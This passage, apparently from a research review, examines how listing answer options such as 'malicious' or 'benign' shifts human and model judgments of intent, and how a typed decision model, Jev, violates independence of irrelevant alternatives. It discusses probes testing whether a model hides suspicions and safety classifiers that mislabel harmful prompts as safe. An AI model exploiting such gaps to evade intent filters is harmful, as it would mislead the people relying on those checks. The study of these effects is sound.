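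### "Knowingly" and "recklessly"

*Contrasting Guilty Minds* (Mott and Solomon, 2026) avoided this problem by keeping the penalty the same. Mock jurors read about Joseph, who steals a car, flees from the police at 90 miles an hour, crosses to the wrong side of a highway and kills another driver. All of them learned that Joseph was guilty of second-degree murder if he caused the death "knowingly", meaning he was aware that death was practically certain. Some also learned that a person acts "recklessly" if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and that Joseph would not be guilty of this murder charge if he had been merely reckless.

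This is the closest human parallel to changing the contrast option for "malicious", because only the alternative changes while the facts and the answer of interest stay the same. The researchers ran five experiments, each with between 198 and 317 people recruited online in 2017. The last experiment used a different story, about a fatal crash in a car race, with "recklessly" as the target and "negligently" as the contrast.

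| How the contrast appeared | Target chosen without contrast | Target chosen with contrast | Shift in log-odds (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Recklessly" as a rival answer | 73% | 17% | 2.56 |
| "Recklessly" in its own yes-or-no question | 58% | 34% | 0.99 |
| The same, with or without legal definitions | 54% | 34% | 0.82 |
| "Recklessly" mentioned in the instructions only | 57% | 44% | 0.51 |
| "Negligently" mentioned in the instructions only | 66% | 48% | 0.71 |

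(These shifts compare the shares of people who gave an answer, so they are not directly comparable with shifts in one model's probabilities.)

The largest effect came from a forced choice. Without the contrast, people chose between "knowingly" and "not knowingly", and 27% chose "not knowingly". With it, they chose between "knowingly", "recklessly" and "neither", and 83% chose one of the last two, which logically should have split the original 27%. This happened partly because the options overlap. American law treats anyone who knowingly causes harm as also reckless, so a juror could believe that Joseph acted knowingly and still find "recklessly" the better description.

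Separate yes-or-no questions remove that difficulty, because people can say yes to both. Most people who said "knowingly" also said "recklessly" (30 of 35 in the first experiment of this kind). The effect was much smaller than in the forced choice but did not go away. Giving people the legal definitions made no detectable difference to the effect, which should worry a developer who hopes a careful definition of "malicious" will keep the word's meaning fixed.

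The effect also appeared when people only read the word "recklessly" and could not choose it as an answer. This result is statistically weaker than the others, and it falls just short of the usual threshold for significance if the analysis includes people who rushed through the survey. However, the researchers repeated the experiment within two days and found the same effect. In the combined sample of 536 people, the share choosing "knowingly" fell from 59% to 46%. Although the contrast changed which word people chose, it barely changed how much they blamed Joseph. In the repeat, their average blame rating on a seven-point scale was 6.5 without the contrast and 6.6 with it.

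Mott and Solomon conclude that "knowingly" has a broader and a narrower meaning, and that seeing "recklessly" makes people use the narrower one. This need not be an error, because a judge who explains recklessness and says that it is not enough for a conviction gives the jury information about what "knowingly" requires. They suggest that the narrower meaning may be the intended legal meaning, and that courts might deliberately use contrasts to convey it. They also note that real juries deliberate, which could change the effect, and that they did not register their analyses in advance.

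In a well-known experiment by Joshua Knobe, people read about a company chairman who approves a plan knowing, but not caring, that it will harm the environment. Asked whether he harmed the environment intentionally, 82% said yes. In *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* (Guglielmo and Malle, 2010), people chose among several descriptions of such behaviour and rarely described a bad side effect as intentional. They distinguished between bringing it about "knowingly" and "intentionally". Some of the 82% may therefore have said yes because they weren't offered a better answer.

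### Describing the alternative

Tversky and Koehler's support theory (1994) deals with judged probability, so it applies more directly to a model that returns numbers. It says that people judge descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can seem more or less likely. Each description A has a level of support s(A), which reflects how much evidence for it comes to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is:

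P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The formula looks like Luce's rule, but support theory also claims that total support usually rises when someone unpacks a description into specific cases. Naming the cases reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes them more vivid. Tversky and Koehler asked people how likely it was that a random death in the United States was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other people judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and the average answers for the three added up to 73%.

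Suppose "malicious" has a support of 10 and "benign" has 40, so the judged probability of "malicious" is 20%. If a developer replaces "benign" with "own phone, helping a relative or writing a story", which has a support of 60, the judged probability of "malicious" falls to 14%. If the developer instead keeps "benign" and replaces "malicious" with "theft, stalking or fraud", which has a support of 15, the judged probability of harm rises to 27%. A perfect reasoner would give the same probability each time if the named cases covered exactly what the original word did.

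The same theory suggests that people assign too little probability to "something else". In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start. When the researchers removed some of the named reasons, people should have moved all of those reasons' probability to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part. Theft may therefore look more likely when the only options are "theft" and "something else" than when the list names the innocent explanations.

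### Offering "don't know"

Schuman and Presser (1981) asked random halves of their samples the same question with and without an explicit "don't know" option. Many more people chose the option when the interviewer offered it than volunteered it when the interviewer did not. In one experiment about a bill that almost nobody had heard of, about three in ten people gave an opinion when the question did not mention "don't know", compared with about one in ten when it did. Leaving out the option can therefore lead people to give opinions they would not otherwise claim to have.

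When surveys offered "don't know", the balance between the two sides usually stayed about the same among people who still gave an opinion, with some exceptions. Schuman and Presser found a similar result when they offered a middle position between two opposing views. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) therefore seems to hold fairly well for "don't know" in surveys. If intent judgments work the same way, adding "unclear" should reduce the shares of both "malicious" and "benign" while leaving the odds between them roughly unchanged.

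### What each theory predicts for "malicious"

None of these researchers asked people whether a chatbot user was benign or malicious, but their theories make fairly specific predictions about it.

| Theory or finding | Change | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Range-frequency theory | Show the request among more dangerous ones | The request seems less malicious, even with the same options |
| Elimination by aspects | Add a second harmless purpose | It takes more from the first harmless purpose than from "malicious" |
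| Attraction effect | Add a less convincing version of "malicious" | "Malicious" rises |
| Compromise effect | Add "extremely malicious" | "Malicious" rises, since it is now in the middle |
| Support theory | Replace "benign" with named harmless purposes | "Malicious" falls |
| Mott and Solomon's contrast effect | Mention "careless" without offering it | "Malicious" falls |
| Survey research | Add "unclear" | Both options fall, and their odds stay about the same |

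Some of these predictions conflict. If a developer offers "theft" and "own phone" and then adds "theft by an organised gang", elimination by aspects predicts that "theft" will lose share to the new option, because the two are similar. The attraction effect predicts that "theft" will gain share, because it now looks like the more sensible of two similar explanations. The odds of "theft" against "own phone" would fall in the first case and rise in the second.

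Another useful test would be to add "careless" as a third option alongside "malicious" and "benign". If people behave like Vidmar's jurors, they will choose both original options less often, but the ratio between the two will barely change. If they behave like Kaplan and Simon's, "careless" will take mostly from "malicious", just as manslaughter took mostly from murder. People would choose "malicious" less often in both cases, so recording only that choice would not distinguish them.

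## What models say about motives when no options are listed

To measure how a list of answers changes a model's judgment, a researcher needs to know how the model answers without one. The word "malicious" on a list adds little if the model often suggests bad motives on its own, but it could introduce the idea if the model hardly ever does.

The most detailed evidence is about whistleblowers rather than chatbot users. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, compared the motives that people and models attribute to someone who learns of wrongdoing at work.

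### A whistleblower's motives in free text

Brotzeller and colleagues asked 201 people, in German, about Stephan, an insurance employee who learns that his colleagues have given customers misleading advice. In different versions of the story, he tells nobody, reports it inside the company, or goes to the financial regulator or a newspaper. The participants explained in their own words why he acted as he did.

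Wu and Shi gave an English translation of the story to Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small open model, and had it complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version. They repeated this after adding one sentence to the story, which either gave Stephan a grudge against the colleagues or mentioned that he had moved an armchair in his apartment. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, sorted all the answers by motive, without labels showing which came from people. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned wanting to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues.

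| What Stephan did | People | Gemma | Gemma, armchair added | Gemma, grudge added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told nobody | 8.5% | 0% | 0% | 69% |
| Reported it internally | 11.8% | 0% | 0% | 61% |
| Went to the regulator | 9.3% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| Went to a newspaper | 16.3% | 1% | 7% | 93% |

Roughly one person in ten suggested a hostile motive, although the story contained no hint of one. Gemma did so in one of 400 completions. It can clearly write about malice, since most of its completions did so when the story supplied a reason for it. Gemma also gave unflattering motives. When Stephan stayed silent, all 100 completions mentioned self-interest, compared with 81% of people's answers.

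The armchair sentence hardly affected the share of answers that named malice, but it changed other answers a good deal. When the story had Stephan report internally, the share that named duty went from 35% to 72%. Free-text shares from a single wording of a story are therefore rough estimates.

The completions can also leave out motives that the model considers possible, because they came from one model finishing one sentence, while the 201 answers came from people with different views. Suppose a model gives the explanations of the phone question the same probabilities as before: 60% own phone, 25% relative, 10% theft and 5% story. If it always writes down the likeliest explanation, it will answer "own phone" every time, and a researcher who counts answers will conclude that it gives theft no weight. Offered only "theft" and "writing a story", the same model would choose theft, so the list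 would reveal a belief that the model already had. Gemma's completions varied, and some named several motives, but they could still have left out a motive that Gemma considered unlikely.

### Ratings of the same motives

Ratings avoid this problem because the researcher names each motive and the model has to give it a number. Wu and Shi collected ratings for a different story, in which a physician, Dr Bauer, learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place. Depending on the version, he tells nobody, the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. The model rated 12 statements one at a time, such as that Dr Bauer wanted to harm others, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). It answered as an imaginary member of the public whose age, gender and student status matched the human samples.

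Gemma rated the wish to harm 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people did, depending on the version. When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, it also rated self-interest about a point lower and concern for others about a point higher. Four Claude models showed the same pattern. When he reported the fraud, they rated the wish to harm 0.08 to 1.71 points lower than people did.

In an earlier study, *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) tested five other models on the physician story, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models largely agreed with people about which versions of Dr Bauer had the better character, but they rated his hostile motives 1.07 points lower on average. People who saw him as hostile also tended to think less of his character, and this link was significantly weaker in four of the five models. This may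 be partly because many of the models' ratings clustered at the top of the scale.

So these models still attribute better motives than people do, even when a researcher explicitly presents the hostile motive. The remaining gap is hard to compare with the gap in free text, because the stories differ and one gap is measured in percentages of answers and the other on a six-point scale. Rating statements one at a time also lets a model reject "wanted to harm others" without endorsing another motive, which a forced choice would require.

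Models are not especially charitable on every kind of question with fixed answers. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to 406 survey questions with those of real respondents. Models leaned clearly towards socially approved answers and towards avoiding harm. But on questions about whether to interpret things benevolently, every model was close to the human average, with shifts between −0.028 and 0.035, compared with an average of 0.066 for harm aversion. In three models that the researchers tested more closely, the overall lean was strongest when the model answered as itself, weaker when it played a respondent, and weakest when it predicted a respondent's choice. Wu and Shi had their models play respondents, so the same models might be more charitable when answering as themselves.

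### Hidden malice or none inferred

A model might give malice a low rating because it infers none, or because it was trained not to express such suspicions about people. Only in the second case could a developer reveal a withheld suspicion by listing "malicious" as an acceptable answer, and the model's verdicts might then change sharply.

Wu and Shi tried to separate these explanations with linear probes, which are simple statistical classifiers that predict a property of a text from the numbers a model computes while processing it. They wrote short texts about 70 everyday events, each with four different stated motives, and trained one probe to recognise each motive. They then applied the probes to the physician story just before Gemma gave its rating.

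The probe's reading and the rating are compared on one scale, where 1 is the level of short texts that state the motive and 0 is the level of texts that state its opposite. Duty is the opposite of wanting to harm, and concern for others is the opposite of self-interest. A rating below the probe's reading suggests that the model is withholding something, and a rating above it suggests exaggeration.

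| Motive | Compliance office: internal | Compliance office: rating | Authorities: internal | Authorities: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

The internal signal for a wish to harm was weak, and Gemma's rating was only slightly lower than the signal, within the statistical uncertainty. Wu and Shi conclude that Gemma was not suppressing a suspicion of malice. Its ratings did exaggerate the good motives, showing much more duty and concern for others than the probes detected.

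The result is more relevant to lists because the researchers took the internal reading after Gemma had read the statement that Dr Bauer wanted to harm others. Naming the motive was therefore not enough to produce a strong signal of it. A sentence giving Dr Bauer a reason for resentment raised the internal reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20.

A little suppression of the wish to harm remains possible, because the estimated differences lie at the lower ends of their 95% intervals. When the story said outright that Dr Bauer wanted to harm his colleague, the internal reading was at least 0.90 in every version, but the rating ranged from 0.52 to 1.02. That looks more like suppression, although the story had already stated the motive. The probes can also miss changes that appear in the ratings. A sentence about a rivalry for a job raised the rating of self-interest by 0.50 but the internal reading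 by only 0.03.

Wu and Shi also changed Gemma's internal state directly by adding the difference between its average states for hostile texts and for dutiful ones. When they added 88% of this difference, Gemma's rating of the wish to harm matched the human average. Its rating of self-interest also rose almost to the human level, but its rating of concern for others, already 0.53 points above the human level, rose to 0.78 points above it. The internal signal evidently affects what the model reports, but it does not separate malice from other bad motives.

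These results come from one model with 12 billion parameters and its reasoning mode switched off. Models can represent other kinds of intent internally without the intent affecting their answers. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, trained probes to detect whether the sender of a message wanted something recognised or evaluated. The probes worked in all six models tested, but three models failed to act on this intent by default.

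### What models assume about users

A model could easily be charitable about Dr Bauer, a whistleblower, and suspicious of a user who asks how to get into a phone. Dr Bauer has already acted, and the fraud is real whatever his motive for reporting it. The user wants the model's help, and any harm would come later. Safety training also teaches models to look for misuse in requests, and presumably does so less for stories about hospital billing.

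In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models what they assume about the user, to study why models flatter users and take their side. In the open version of their method, a model gives its top three explanations of the user, each with a probability. When one user asked whether it was wrong to ignore reserved parking signs at supermarkets, GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.5 to frustration with the signs, 0.3 to a wish for justification and 0.2 to rebellion against social norms.

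The researchers collected such answers for 500 prompts from each of six datasets. For prompts about personal advice and conflicts, the most frequent two-word phrase was "seeking validation". For a dataset of more general chatbot use, the main theme was creative writing. A wish to harm somebody was not a main theme in any dataset, but most of the prompts asked for advice, medical information or trivia, which gives little reason to suspect such a wish.

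In the fixed version of the method, the model scores the user from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions, such as seeking emotional support or being right. None of the nine is a harmful purpose, so the scores can't record a judgment that the user means harm. Cheng and colleagues included validation-seeking partly because it came up so often in the open answers. A developer could write a list of intentions the same way, by collecting free-text explanations of a few hundred messages and turning the common ones into options. If models rarely mention malice unprompted, though, the developer would also need explanations from people.

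The stated assumptions seem to reflect something real in the models. The largest models' fixed scores distinguished users roughly as human annotators did, at about 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adjusting the internal signals linked to these scores also changed how much the models flattered users. But asking for the scores could make a model's next reply more flattering, so asking about motives may change a model's behaviour as well as measure it.

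People's judgments of a user's purpose also depend on whom the user is addressing. Cheng and colleagues showed people messages that implicitly sought reassurance and asked which of three kinds of support the sender might want. People chose reassurance or emotional support 94% of the time when the message was for another person and 58% when it was for an AI. Models gave these messages high scores for validation-seeking, as if they were addressed to another person.

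In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on invented articles, papers and forum threads about why people use AI chatbots. One copy's training texts described users as mostly exploiting others. The texts for the other copies described users as mostly helping others, pursuing legitimate goals of their own or wanting to finish a task. The copy trained on texts about exploitation attributed negative intent to 78% of benign requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. It also revised this judgment less when the researchers showed it a user's earlier requests.

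The other models' low rate resembles Gemma's one completion in 400 about Stephan. But benign requests give a model little reason for suspicion, so these figures do not show how readily it would suspect the sender of an ambiguous one. Kumar and colleagues also used the open method on 300 requests for advice and counted words related to manipulation, deception, coercion or gaining an advantage over others. Such words appeared in 36% of the distrustful copy's descriptions of users and in 8% or less of the other models'. This count might also include descriptions of users who complain that someone is manipulating them. The models' stated beliefs about users shifted even when documents about exploitation made up only 1% of the training text, so how readily a model suspects a user may vary a lot between models.

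When prompts are harder, a model's charitable free-text explanation of the user's motive can do more damage. For *Paved with True Intents*, annotators and the model Llama-3.1-8B each described in a sentence what the senders of difficult safety prompts wanted. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the annotators' descriptions scored 0.62 against one another, and the model's scored 0.50 against theirs. After the model was trained on the human descriptions, 64% of its remaining errors on such prompts were harmful prompts it labelled safe, often after describing the sender's goal as innocent, as the prompt had framed it. *Paved with True Intents* also describes cases from ordinary chatbot conversations in which two versions of the model explained the user's goal in nearly the same words but gave opposite labels.

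Models that write out their reasoning before answering sometimes mention the user's intent without being asked about it. In *SafeRBench*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave 1,128 plainly harmful requests to 19 such models. The smallest version of DeepSeek-R1 commented on the user's intent before turning to a safer response for 29% of requests, the lowest share, and a version of Qwen3 did so for 93%, the highest. Since some of these models often failed to do this even when the harm was plain, they may have done it less for ambiguous requests, but the researchers did not test that.

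### Using a motive once it is known

A model may identify a speaker's motive and still fail to account for it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in three experiments in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* In the simplest, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated differences between numbers of coloured dots and then saw another player's number. The models revised their estimates less when the other player had offered the number as advice than when the models had secretly seen the player's real answer. People do the same, because advice can be an attempt to mislead.

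Another experiment used product recommendations. The person recommending might be a stranger or a friend, for example, and might earn nothing or $1,000 from it. The researchers compared the models' trust in each recommendation with a formula in which the speaker values an outcome at

R = λR_L + (1 − λ)R_S

Here R_L is what the listener gains, R_S is what the speaker gains, and λ runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely generous one. A rational listener works backwards from this to decide how much a recommendation is worth. GPT-4o's answers had a 0.91 correlation with the formula's. The correlation was lower for the reasoning models, at 0.71 for o1 and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

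The agreement almost disappeared with real advertisements. When three models judged products from the transcripts of 300 YouTube sponsorships, correlations with the formula ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. The researchers then added a sentence telling the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, especially its intentions and incentives. The correlation rose in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, and the rise was significant in eight. The largest rise was from −0.01 to 0.31, still far below the results for the simple recommendations.

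### What adding "malicious" might do

The advertising experiment is the best evidence here that a list could bring up a motive the model would otherwise have neglected. Adding one sentence about motives changed the judgments, even though it contained no new facts about the advertiser. Support theory describes a similar effect in people, who find a possibility more likely once somebody names it. But the added sentence was an instruction rather than an answer option, and although the judgments then fit the formula more closely, that does not necessarily mean the model was more suspicious. The grudge experiment is weaker evidence because it changes the request rather than the options. A grudge gives the model a reason to infer malice, much as changing "a phone" to "my ex-girlfriend's phone" would.

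The whistleblower ratings support the opposite prediction, that models remain charitable when options are listed. The researchers named the hostile motive in the question, and the models still rated it lower than people did. This seems most likely to carry over to lists with a convincing harmless option. A charitable model can choose "benign" from "malicious or benign", but given "theft or writing a story", it may choose "theft" because writing a story is so unlikely.

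A researcher could test both predictions on the same ambiguous requests. The model would first give several explanations in its own words with a probability for each, as in Cheng and colleagues' open method. In a separate conversation, it would then choose between "malicious" and "benign". If the harmful explanations totaled 10% and "malicious" also got 10%, the list would only have recorded the model's existing judgment. If "malicious" got 30%, the odds of harm would have risen from 1:9 to 3:7, a shift of 1.35 nats, and the word itself would be a likely cause.

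## Adding or replacing an option

Rajput and colleagues studied Jev, a typed decision model, and found that every kind of option they added to a list changed the relative odds of two others. Jev therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). None of the options concerned harm, so the results apply to judgments of malice only by analogy.

### Typed decision models

A program often needs one answer from a short list, such as which department should handle a complaint or whether a command is safe to run. A typed decision model gives the program probabilities instead of text to interpret. Unlike a conventional classifier, which is limited to the labels it was trained on, it accepts a new list with every request, and it can answer several questions about the same text at once.

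The company TypeSafe released Jev on 15 September 2026. In *Typed Decision Models*, Tang and Zheng (2026) reviewed 28 early studies of Jev and similar models and found no good evidence that the format itself makes answers more accurate. Jev's clear advantages are speed and price. Rajput and colleagues made 299,463 calls to it for about $7.

Jev answers three types of question. A "Choice" question has a list of options whose probabilities add up to one, a "Noul" question returns the probability of "yes", and a "Score" question uses an ordered scale. A developer could therefore list the phone question's four explanations in one Choice question, or ask a separate Noul question about whether each is true.

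TypeSafe has not published how Jev works, but the *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) describes open models of two designs. Some score each option separately and rescale the scores to add up to one. Luce's choice rule holds automatically in these models, since a new option changes only the total used for rescaling. Others read the whole list together, so the wording of one option can affect the score of another. TypeSafe says that Jev combines the two for very long lists, scoring options independently before it makes an explicit choice, but none of the studies that Tang and Zheng reviewed tested this.

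### The experiment on Jev

Rajput and colleagues fixed their hypotheses, texts and analysis code before measuring anything. They used 1,000 bank messages, 1,000 general requests and 500 news items, each with a known correct label. They first showed Jev each text with the full set of labels. The wrong label that got the highest probability became the correct label's rival. For a customer asking about a new card, for example, the correct label might be "card arrival" and the rival "card delivery estimate".

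They then offered only the correct label and its rival, and measured how the odds between the two changed when they added a third option. The third option was an unrelated topic, a random label from the same set, the label most similar to the correct one, the label most similar to the rival, or a paraphrase of the rival. They used every possible order of the options and averaged the log-odds over matching pairs of orders, so a preference for whichever label came first would cancel out.

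They measured shifts only on the 647 texts for which both labels had received at least 5% in the first step. Jev was nearly certain about the other texts. An ambiguous request is more like one of the 647, although each of those had a correct answer.

Random variation was a harder problem. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports that in 1,000 exact repeats, Jev made the same choice 98% of the time but returned identical probabilities only 41% of the time. So even if adding an option has no effect, the measured log-odds will differ a little between lists, and the average size of these differences will be positive.

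Rajput and colleagues corrected for this by running every list twice. Let ΔL be the measured shift in log-odds, n₃ the difference between the two runs of the three-option list, and n₂ the difference between the two runs of the two-option list. For each text they calculated:

y = (ΔL)² − (n₃² + n₂²) / 2

On average, the squared shift equals the square of the real effect plus the noise variance of both lists. The difference between two runs of the same list contains the noise of both runs, so its square averages twice that list's noise variance, and half of that square is the right amount to subtract. The average of y is then the average squared effect, and its square root is the typical shift.

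Suppose the real shift is 0.3 nats and the noise in each list's log-odds has a standard deviation of 0.1. The squared measured shift averages 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.11. The correction averages (0.02 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.02, and subtracting it leaves 0.09, whose square root is 0.3. If the real shift were zero, the corrected average would also be zero, but without the correction, the typical shift would come out as 0.14 nats.

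### One added option

| Option added | Typical shift in nats (bank, general, news) | Average shift towards the correct label | Share of probability it took (bank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated topic | 0.20, 0.23, 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.1% |
| Random label | 0.20, 0.21, 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.1% |
| Similar to the correct label | 0.31, 0.26, 0.24 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| Similar to the rival | 0.32, 0.24, 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.3% |
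| Paraphrase of the rival | 0.52, 0.43, 0.56 | 0.36 | 10.4% |

(The average shifts combine the bank messages and general requests, with the new option listed last.)

For the bank messages and general requests, typical shifts ranged from 0.20 to 0.52 nats, enough to multiply or divide the odds by 1.2 to 1.7. If a label has a 70% probability against its rival, a shift of 0.3 nats changes that to 63% or 76%, depending on the direction.

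The unrelated topic is the most surprising case. Jev gave it almost no probability, yet adding it changed the odds between the other two options, which rescaling cannot explain. A sensible reasoner might treat an added option as evidence about which messages the bank receives, but a news topic provides little evidence about whether a customer's card has arrived. Jev probably processes the options together, as Rajput and colleagues suggest, although they did not test the mechanism.

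Adding a label similar to the rival took probability mainly from the rival, which is the similarity effect that Tversky described in people. On average, the results rule out an attraction effect, which would have made the rival more probable. Adding a label similar to the correct one had almost no average effect, but the typical shift was about 0.3 nats. The label must have raised the odds for some messages and lowered them for others, so a developer could not correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

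The average effect of the label similar to the rival rose from 0.10 to 0.18 nats when that label came first on the list. Replacing the labels' names with neutral ones such as "Option 37" and moving the original names into the descriptions did not reduce the effect.

These shifts rarely changed the final answer. Adding any option other than a paraphrase changed Jev's top choice for 5% to 6% of bank messages, compared with 1% when the researchers repeated the question unchanged. Among contested bank messages, the top choice changed for 14% to 16%. Accuracy over all texts stayed at about 85% to 86%, so a researcher who measured only accuracy would have missed the effect.

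### A paraphrase of the rival

Adding a paraphrase of the rival label is like adding "harmless" to a list that already contains "benign". Before the change, the correct label averaged 65.6% and the rival 34.4%.

| | Correct label | Rival | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luce's rule predicts | 49% | 26% | 26% |
| Elimination by aspects predicts | 66% | 17% | 17% |
| Jev answered | 64% | 24% | 12% |

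Jev kept the correct label near its original probability, as elimination by aspects predicts, but gave the paraphrase only a third of the rival's share instead of half. The log odds of the correct label against the original rival rose by 0.37 nats, while its log odds against both wordings together fell by 0.11 nats.

The fall of 0.11 nats is the better measure of the mistake, and it divides the odds by only 1.1, so Jev handles paraphrases fairly well on average by this measure. But in a quarter of cases it gave the paraphrase a higher probability than the original wording, so a developer who looked only at the original label could seriously underestimate that answer's probability.

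Exact copies of an option cause larger problems. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) gave three decision models lists of five options that were identical except for a random code, so each should have received 20%. The average gap between the highest and lowest copies was 17 to 26 percentage points for Jev, 37 to 77 for Liquid AI's d1, and 51 to 79 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, depending on the dataset. The latter two models usually chose the first copy.

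### Longer lists

Rajput and colleagues also extended lists from 2 options to 255, the most Jev accepts. They added either unrelated labels or other labels from the same set until these ran out. The brackets show how much the typical shift multiplies or divides the odds.

| Options on the list | Unrelated labels added | Labels from the same set added |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 nats (1.3) | 0.26 nats (1.3) |
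| 16 | 0.53 nats (1.7) | 0.42 nats (1.5) |
| 64 | 0.83 nats (2.3) | 0.60 nats (1.8) |
| 255 | 1.02 nats (2.8) | 0.80 nats (2.2) |

A shift of 1 nat in the log-odds can turn a probability of 70% into 46% or 86%. With 255 options, the unrelated labels also tended to lower the odds of the correct label, and accuracy fell from 85% to 81%. Labels from the same set barely reduced accuracy with up to 64 options. A developer who tunes a cut-off on a list of four intentions should therefore tune it again before using a list of 16.

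By contrast, other questions in the same call had no measurable effect on Jev. The researchers added as many as 128 unrelated yes-or-no questions and, in separate tests, a question about one of the two labels. The average probability of the correct label changed by less than 0.0006 in each test. People in Mott and Solomon's experiments, however, chose "knowingly" less often after merely reading about "recklessly".

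Not every decision model keeps questions apart this well. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested 21 open models and found that 19 kept them apart. One of the two exceptions, Bespoke-Nimble-9B, reads every question in the request before answering each one. In the worst test, changing the order of the questions moved more than 90% of the probability to different answers.

### Scoring options separately

If reading the options together causes the problem, scoring each one separately should prevent it. Rajput and colleagues tested this on two small open models, Kev-4B and Qwen3.5-4B-Base.

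| | Jev | Kev-4B | Qwen3.5-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of the list | Not public | Scores each option separately | Reads the whole list in the prompt |
| Typical shift from one added option | 0.20–0.52 nats | 0.01–0.03 nats | 0.70–1.10 nats |
| Accuracy on contested texts, 2 options | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| Accuracy on contested texts, 255 options | 63% | 58% | 50% |

(The 255-option lists contained unrelated labels.)

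Kev-4B kept the odds almost constant but had the weakness that Debreu pointed out in Luce's rule. Adding a paraphrase of the rival lowered the log odds of the correct label against both wordings together by 0.56 nats, about five times as much as in Jev. Kev-4B also lost more accuracy on long lists, because every wrong option took its own share of the probability. Adding a single option changed Qwen's odds by a factor of two or three in either direction. But Qwen was right only slightly more often than chance with two options, so its results may be weak evidence about stronger chat models that read a list in the same way.

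A developer can make Jev score options separately by asking a yes-or-no question about each one. When Rajput and colleagues tried this, adding options changed the ratio between two "yes" probabilities by less than 0.02 nats. But the option with the highest "yes" probability was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's choice from a list. With 128 options, the difference grew to nearly 16 points (69% against 85%). Munot also found that when a text had several correct options and the aim was to find exactly those, asking separate questions lowered the best achievable accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

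Asking about each option separately can still give better probabilities. Tang and Zheng cite a study that simulated population experiments, in which Jev's separate answers, rescaled to add up to one, were much better calibrated than its answers to a list. A model is well calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time, but such a model may still be bad at picking the top answer.

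Other tests conflict on which format is better calibrated. Deußer, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, found that answers to lists were well calibrated, while separate questions about many labels produced too many high probabilities of "yes". When the labels were 28 emotions, for instance, nothing in the separate questions indicated that usually only one or two applied. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, found the reverse for true-or-false statements. The yes-or-no answers seemed well calibrated, but a list of "true" and "false" hid Jev's uncertainty. Porcedda attributes this to a hidden "uncertain" share, which a two-option list removes by rescaling the other two. If the shares were 30% true, 10% false and 60% uncertain, the list would show 75% for "true".

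Li and colleagues report that TypeSafe describes list answers as relative to the options and yes-or-no answers as absolute. Even when they told Jev that exactly one of three labels applied, its list answer and yes-or-no answer for the same label differed by 0.09 on average.

The 8.7-point loss may matter less for a safety filter that acts only on "malicious". The loss is in how often Jev picks the right option out of several, but such a filter needs only one reliable probability. A yes-or-no question about malice would not depend on which harmless purposes the developer had thought of. The developer would still have to check on real requests that the probabilities are calibrated, which none of these studies did.

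Separate scoring may not always come with lower accuracy, either. Feng tested three ways of changing the list on the same 21 open models, using invented cases from 12 fields, including content moderation. A model passed a test if the rescaled probabilities of the remaining options agreed to within 0.05. On average, models passed 87% of the tests that added an irrelevant option, 72% of those that removed an option, and 67% of those that offered only two options. Open-Jev-9B passed every test and was 88.4% accurate, less than a percentage point below the most accurate model, but it was slow, taking about four seconds per request.

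These pass rates are probably higher than they would be for ambiguous requests. Most of Feng's questions had a clear answer, and a probability close to 0 or 1 hardly moves even when the odds change a lot. A model that ignores the text and gives every option the same probability would pass all three tests.

### Removing the strongest option

Munot removed options from lists with several correct answers. One task was to choose every passage that helps answer a question, such as which of two tennis players is older. Jev gave 93% to the passage with one player's birth date and 7% to the passage with the other's, although the answer requires both.

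Across 7,405 such questions, Jev gave the lower-ranked correct passage an average probability of 17%. After Munot removed the top one, its average rose to 66%. Most of this rise is ordinary rescaling. Where the remaining options had together held at least 10%, rescaling alone would have given an average of 80%, and Jev gave 67%. Across the three models and three datasets, the predicted and actual averages differed by 1 to 13 percentage points. These averages could hide larger shifts in opposite directions, as averages did for some of the options that Rajput and colleagues added.

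The tennis example also shows a risk of listing overlapping intentions, such as "curious" and "malicious". If a message fits both and a model puts almost all the probability on "curious", the low figure for "malicious" does not mean that malice is unlikely. A filter that used only that figure would let the message through, even if the same model would have chosen "malicious" without "curious" on the list.

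### Decoys and context in generative models

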